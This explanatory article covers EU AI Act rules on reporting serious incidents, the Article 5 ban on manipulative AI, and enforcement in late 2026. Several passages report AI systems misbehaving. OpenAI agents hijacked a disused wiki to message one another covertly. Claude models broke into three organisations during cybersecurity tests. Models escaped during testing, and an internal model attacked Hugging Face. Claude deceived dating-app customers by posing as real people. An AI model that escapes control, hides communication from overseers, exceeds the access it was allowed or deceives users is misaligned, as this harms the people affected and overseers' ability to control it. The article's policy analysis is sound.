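A signatory must send a first report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, when it knows or reasonably suspects that its model contributed to serious harm, even indirectly. The deadline runs from the day the signatory learns that its model was involved.

| Deadline | Type of harm | Where the cases fit |
|---|---|---|
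| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | An attack that permanently disables a power station |
| 5 days | Serious cybersecurity breach | The GTG-1002 intrusions |
| 10 days | A death | A fatal release of a pathogen |
| 15 days | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | An influence campaign that illegally profiles voters |
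| No deadline | None of the above | Suspicious research; a campaign that only changes opinions |

Anthropic spent ten days mapping the GTG-1002 campaign after detecting it, so under these rules its first report would have been due about halfway through. It could have left gaps in that report and filled them later, since signatories send updates on unresolved cases at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving them.

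The two-day category is narrow because the disruption must be both serious and irreversible. Break-ins like those at the two Swiss infrastructure operators, which caused no major disruption, would have a five-day deadline if they happened in the EU. A power cut that engineers repaired the same evening might also have a five-day deadline.

None of Anthropic's five biological cases would have a reporting deadline, because nobody has shown that the research hurt anyone. An influence campaign would have one only if it caused a listed harm, such as a breach of data-protection law, and changing a million votes is not a listed harm. Companies must therefore assess the risk of mass manipulation in advance, but may not have to report it when it happens.

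The rules on near misses partly fill this gap. A near miss is a situation that could have become a serious incident but didn't. Near misses have no deadline of their own, but companies must consider them when identifying risks. If one seriously weakens the case that a model's risk is acceptable, the company must send the AI Office an updated report on the model. Anthropic's chikungunya case might reach regulators this way, though it is debatable whether a project of unknown purpose "could have" become an attack.

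The rules are unclear when a model misbehaves without clear harm, as a 2026 case shows. That spring, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, in roughly 18,000 posts. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI reported this to the Commission, which would not say when it received the report. Nobody had stolen anything or shown measurable harm, so it was unclear which reporting deadline applied. The case also points to a larger weakness, because companies can only report incidents they know about, and outside researchers had discovered this one.

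These rules will probably widen the differences in evidence between the three fields. Cyber intrusions have a clear category, so the AI Office should receive more reports about them over time. Biology may produce few formal reports unless somebody is hurt. In persuasion, the duty to assess the risk should lead to more experiments, but not to a count of real campaigns.

Much of the new evidence may also stay unpublished. Companies give the AI Office their full reports but publish summaries only where doing so is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, a limit that CSET criticises. Regulators could soon know much more about manipulation than the researchers who study it. The AI Office could reduce that gap by publishing totals for incidents and near misses without naming the companies.

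### The ban on manipulative AI

Separately from the code, Article 5 of the AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems. The ban has applied since February 2025 to systems of any size, including those from companies that never signed the code. It covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and significant harm must at least be reasonably likely.

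Again, this does not require past harm, but the ban is much narrower than the code's definition. It requires a changed decision, not just a changed belief. It also requires that the person would not have made that decision otherwise, which is hard to prove for any one person. In the petition experiments, AI clearly increased the number of signatures, but nobody can tell which signers would have signed anyway. The ban also covers distorting a group's behaviour, so a randomised experiment could still be useful evidence.

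The polite, fact-based chatbots in the election experiments probably wouldn't break this rule. The secret Reddit accounts were clearly deceptive, but it would be hard to show that they led anyone to a harmful decision. The rule fits the dating apps on which Claude played invented people much better, if those apps had users in the EU, because customers paid to keep talking to characters they thought were real. As in California, the law is easier to apply to deception that costs people money than to deception that changes their political views.

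Since August 2026, the Act has also required chatbots to tell users that they are talking to AI. Lena-Maria Böswald, a policy researcher at the think tank Interface, told Soares that AI has significant persuasive power even when users know that it is AI. The election experiments support this claim, since participants knew they were talking to AI and still changed their views.

The AI Office enforces the ban for systems whose provider also made the underlying model and for those built into the largest online platforms and search engines, according to the European Commission's notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). National authorities enforce it for most others. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that by March 2026 only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact points for this work.

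### Enforcement in late 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of the most advanced models received extra questions about their Article 55 duties.

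In October the Commission sent further requests to OpenAI, about the attack on Hugging Face, and to Anthropic, about Claude models that had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, says the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing their replies.

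The cases could fail because the Act exempts research, and both companies' models escaped during tests. OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was internal and never released. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption applies, the Act would not cover incidents that provide some of the clearest evidence of what advanced models can do.

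The AI Office also has few people to check what companies tell it. In July 2026 it had 38 staff working on AI safety, but the chairs had recommended 100. In an open letter that Uuk describes, campaigners and researchers asked the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' evaluation results, because the strictest duties depend on what the companies themselves declare.

With so few staff, the choice of priorities matters. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research organisation, suggested to Soares that enforcement could start with cyber risks, but warned against ignoring biological ones just because there had been no visible "warning shot". All the incident inquiries reported so far concern AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems.
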